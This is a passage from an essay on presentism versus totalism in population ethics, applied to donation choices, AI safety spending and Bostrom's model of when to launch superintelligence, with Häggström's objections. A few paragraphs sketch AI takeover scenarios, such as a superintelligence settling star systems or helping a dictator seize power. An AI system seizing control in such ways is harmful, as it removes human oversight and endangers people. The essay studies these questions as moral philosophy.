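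Passing this test doesn't make the package the best way to save lives. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of an event that kills five billion people saves five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, about fifteen times GiveWell's figure for bednets. With a 0.5-point cut, the cost per life falls to $16,000, still about three times GiveWell's figure. So a presentist can consistently tell the US government to spend hundreds of billions on preventing catastrophes and tell a donor to buy bednets.

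### Comparing causes for a donor

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, makes the donor's comparison directly. ("X-risks" are existential risks.) It gives these rough costs of saving one existing human life, or doing an equivalent amount of good for animals:

| Cause | Cost per life | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125–$1,250 | $100 million to $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points |
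| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion removes a hundredth of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 | ten times as effective as global health |
| Pandemics | $1,000 | a 3% risk, with a source's cost estimate divided by about 100 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes a hundredth of a 40% risk; war kills five billion |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate |

Reducing any risk in the table looks more cost-effective than global health work, but the estimates are so uncertain that the post treats the causes as roughly equal for presentists. It concludes that a strong preference for reducing existential risk may depend on caring about future people.

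That caution seems justified. The range for existential risk in general is the target of a proposed fund, not an estimate of what any project has achieved. The pandemic figure was $104,000 before an optimistic adjustment. The nuclear estimate takes its cost from the pandemic one, but uses $25 billion where the source had $250 billion. With the larger number, the nuclear estimate would be $12,500. A strict presentist should also ignore most of the benefit to animals, because farmed chickens live for two years at most and nearly all the birds that a welfare reform would help have not hatched yet.

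The comparison also depends on what the next donation would buy. A newsletter quoted in reply to the post suggests that removing the first percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion, which would save lives 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. The next point might cost over $100 billion, which would cut the advantage to less than twofold. That tenfold rise in cost could be enough for a presentist to give elsewhere, though it would hardly matter to a totalist who expects 100 trillion future people.

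### Being unsure who counts

All these calculations assume certainty about presentism. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) ask what someone should do if she also gives some credence to totalism. They examine the proposal that she should maximise expected moral value. To compare two options this way, she multiplies how much better one is than the other under each theory by her credence in that theory, then adds the results.

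In their example, people alive today can give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to make imminent extinction less likely by 1 in 100,000. Humanity otherwise lasts another million years, with seven billion new people per century. Extinction here means only that no later generation exists, as in Parfit's case, so a presentist counts only the sacrifice, which is equivalent to losing seven million lives. A totalist also counts 70 trillion future lives, of which the sacrifice saves 700 million in expectation. After subtracting the equivalent of seven million lives, the totalist's reason in favour is 99 times as strong as the presentist's reason against. For someone unsure which view is right, the case for the sacrifice is therefore stronger if her credence in totalism is more than about 1% of her credence in presentism.

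The same method changes the choice from bednets to AI safety, even at the cautious risk estimate of 0.1%. A billion dollars spent on bednets saves 250,000 lives at $4,000 each. Spent on AI safety, it saves 80,000 existing lives and, if totalism is true, the equivalent of a billion future ones. With a 1% credence in totalism, the future lives add ten million to the 80,000. A credence of about 1 in 6,000 is enough to make AI safety the better choice.

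This depends on a common scale for the two theories. Greaves and Ord's calculation assumes that a given benefit to a living person has the same value under both, which is natural, since the theories seem to disagree only about whose welfare counts. Other methods rescale the theories so that each has equal influence, for instance by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size under both. Totalism then dominates much less easily, and Greaves and Ord don't claim that it would do so in realistic cases.

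Many people will object that a theory shouldn't determine what we do just because it implies that the stakes are enormous. Somebody who is 99% sure of presentism would act like a totalist whenever the future is large enough. Greaves and Ord compare this to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile in expectation. Greaves and Ord admit that it would not be unreasonable to treat their result as a reason to reject the method.

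They reply that preventing extinction is more like buying insurance. It makes sense to insure a house against a fire that has well under a 1% chance of happening, and they think an honest inquirer should give totalism a credence of at least 1%, because every theory in population ethics has serious problems. This is persuasive for the 0.1% sacrifice, which is small, especially as most people already think extinction would be very bad. It is less persuasive when the calculations depend on a credence of 1 in 6,000.

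A presentist who rejects the method still needs some way to act on her doubts. She could follow the theory she finds most likely, but if she were divided among many theories and had only 10% credence in that one, she could end up choosing an option that she was 90% sure was much worse.

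## What does presentism imply about AI risk?

Greaves and MacAskill anticipate the objection that preventing extinction matters so much only if we count people who may never be born. They reply that AI risk is different because an AI takeover need not leave the future empty. More resources would probably help a superintelligence with whatever it was trying to do, so it might settle other star systems and keep a vast workforce, perhaps of AIs whose welfare matters. A dictator who seized power with its help might also want a great many human subjects. If a huge population will exist either way, AI safety work improves future lives instead of adding them, so someone who is neutral about creating happy people can still care about it.

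Person-affecting views differ on whether an AI takeover would be worse for future beings. Suppose a trillion beings will live at a welfare level of 80 if AI goes well, and a different trillion will live at 10 if AI takes over. A wide view treats the two groups as counterparts, so the takeover leaves each being 70 worse off. A presentist counts no loss, because none of these beings exists yet. A necessitarian also counts no loss, because none of them exists in both futures.

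Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their reply doesn't work against "narrow" views, on which we can't compare two outcomes that contain different people. They consider such views implausible for exactly that reason. Presentism is slightly different, since it does compare the two futures and ranks them as equally good if people alive now do equally well in both. But presentism gives the same verdict in the case of future bliss or hell, so anyone who has already accepted it there has no new reason to give up presentism.

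A presentist therefore judges an AI takeover by what it does to the eight billion people alive today. If it left them comfortable but ruined the billion years after them, she would have little reason to object.

### How much to spend on AI safety

Even if only people alive now count, their lives may be enough to justify spending a lot to reduce AI risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million value that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

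In Jones's model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and AI safety for about ten years. Humanity then either goes extinct or survives, and if it survives she enjoys the rest of her life. She should keep spending on safety until another dollar would cost her as much welfare now as it would add to her expected welfare later. This gives the formula

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income she spends on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of her remaining life divided by a year's consumption. A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so she should spend a little under 2% of her income.

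Nobody knows how well the spending would work. In Jones's main case, the risk starts at 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%, typically because the risk was low and the money did little to reduce it.

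These results seem too high, apparently because of a units error. In the main case, spending 15.8% of income for ten years comes to about $88,000 per person. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model measures spending in ten-year periods but bases the value of life on an annual figure, so it makes life ten times too valuable.

With consistent units, the rough answer of 1.8% falls to about 0.2%, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the lower of the two median answers was 5%. At that risk, the best amount in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. But if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, instead of half, the best amount is zero again.

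The result therefore depends heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk, and estimates of this differ widely. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk. In Jones's main case, the same amount removes less than one part in 50,000.

Jones's typical American is also selfish: she counts her own death but not the deaths of people abroad. A presentist counts everyone alive, about 24 times the population of the United States. If she values each of those lives at $10 million, some spending is worthwhile even in the corrected main case, though she might save more lives by buying bednets.

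### When to launch superintelligence

Spending on safety needn't delay AI, but many people also want to slow its development. For a presentist, delay does serious harm if superintelligence could cure ageing, because people alive today will die while they wait. Bostrom compares our situation to that of a patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill him.

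His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

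(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and x must be below about 33%.

International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reasonably describes the long lifespan as theoretical, because it follows from an assumed death rate that nobody has shown AI can achieve.

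The 97% threshold also depends on how much we value distant years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today and 40 expected years about 18, so the threshold falls to 44%. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the threshold at the same discount rate rises to 72%.

Risk aversion lowers the figure again. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Bostrom models this by making each additional year worth less than the one before, so a life twice as long is only about 1.7 times as good. This adjustment reduces the 72% to 61%.

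The more realistic choice is when to launch, not whether to. Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. It is best to wait until the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), ρ is the discount rate and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk is already below p, we should launch immediately. The table applies this formula to an initial risk of 50%.

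| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discount rate | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 7.8 years | 9% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% |

If the risk falls by 5% a year and there is no discounting, it is 32% after 8.8 years. Waiting another year would raise the chance of success from 68% to nearly 70%, a relative gain of about 2.4%. But about 2.5% of people would die in that year, so there is no longer any point in waiting.

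Slow safety progress can favour launching immediately, because people die faster than the odds of a successful launch improve. Fast progress also shortens the wait, because the safety work is soon finished. Discounting generally lengthens the wait by making the centuries after a successful launch less valuable, but it can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better than life now.

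Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, when they can test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, and longer if tests keep going badly. A leading developer could pause for as long as its lead over competitors lasts. He is more worried about government bans, which could become permanent or push the work into military programmes.

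Other ways to extend life would reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom thinks that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of us could still expect to be alive. But the old and the sick have less time to wait than others, so a presentist who gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch.

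### What a year's delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) gave total utilitarians and people with person-affecting views different advice about speed and safety. He calculated that for total utilitarians, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so they should always put safety first.

A person-affecting utilitarian has a harder choice. If nobody alive today will live much longer than people do now, each of us would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considers that loss comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. But if there is even a 1% chance that some of us will survive to enjoy the settlement of space, we could lose far more, so she has to balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before space is settled.

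About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. Suppose, as a simplification, that a successful AI launch would end all these deaths at once and a failed one would kill everybody. If only existing people count, a year's delay must reduce the risk of failure by at least 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, because that saves 62 million lives in expectation, as many as die during the delay. If we also count 100 trillion expected future people, a reduction of about 0.00006 percentage points is enough.

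Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year. The presentist should launch when it reaches about 16%, after about 23 years. The totalist should wait until it is about 0.001%, which takes more than 200 years. This illustration ignores other dangers during the wait. It also assumes that an earlier launch would have saved everyone who dies in the meantime, although that launch might have failed.

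The presentist's 23-year wait is much longer than the 8.8 years in the table, mainly because Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate produces the right average life expectancy, but it is about three times the actual death rate. In his model, 22% of people die in the first ten years, compared with about 8% at the actual rate of 62 million deaths a year. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Death rates among people alive today will rise as they age, so on these assumptions about safety the best wait is probably between 9 and 23 years.

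### Objections to the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is alarmed that Bostrom counts only people alive today. He suspects that the analysis encourages policymakers to rush, while its stated limits let Bostrom disown its conclusions.

Bostrom states the person-affecting assumption in his abstract and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a later discussion, he added that he would not argue that this stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", where competing moral theories bargain over what to do. That seems a reasonable way to do philosophy. Häggström's worry about how people will use the paper is also reasonable, because they can easily quote Bostrom's line that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" and leave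 out the assumption, even though he restates it in the same paragraph.

The surgery analogy raises the question of consent, since patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom responds that we can work out what would serve people's interests without settling who should make the decision. This is true, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand. Even if a gamble would lengthen my life on average, it doesn't follow that a company may take it on my behalf.

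Häggström also objects that the models measure welfare and leave out most of what people want. Many parents, for example, would give up years of their own lives for their children. Bostrom replies that such concerns roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake.

That reply doesn't cover the wish that humanity should survive. Bostrom concedes that many people have this wish, but he leaves it for a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. The wish could make a large difference to when we should launch. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, his model gives a life expectancy of 774 years if we launch at the best time, which is after 8.8 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for humanity's sake could wait nearly 22 years,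 which would reduce the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. A presentist can count this wish if she counts the wishes of the dead.

The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. If a takeover could keep existing people alive in misery for centuries, a presentist has to count that suffering. A 1% chance of 1,400 terrible years could cancel out a 1% chance of 1,400 wonderful ones, which would lower the acceptable risk.

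Another objection compares the gamble with a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom's simplest model treats this deal as equivalent to a 97% chance that everybody dies, because the expected number of years is the same. Most people would find the deal monstrous. Yet if we care about future generations at all, the gamble seems worse, because the deal leaves 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

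Bostrom answers that the simplest model shows only when a launch increases life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. His later models are more cautious, but critics can raise the same objection to those models' results, for instance by imagining a deal that kills 32% of people. He also suggests that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the deal's outcome is very unequal because some people die so that others can live for centuries.

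The point about inequality is good. The comparison with allowing progress is less convincing for the developer who launches the system, since he knowingly exposes everyone else to the danger. In any case, a presentist who simply adds up existing people's welfare can't appeal to either distinction, so she has to say that the deal and the gamble are equally good.
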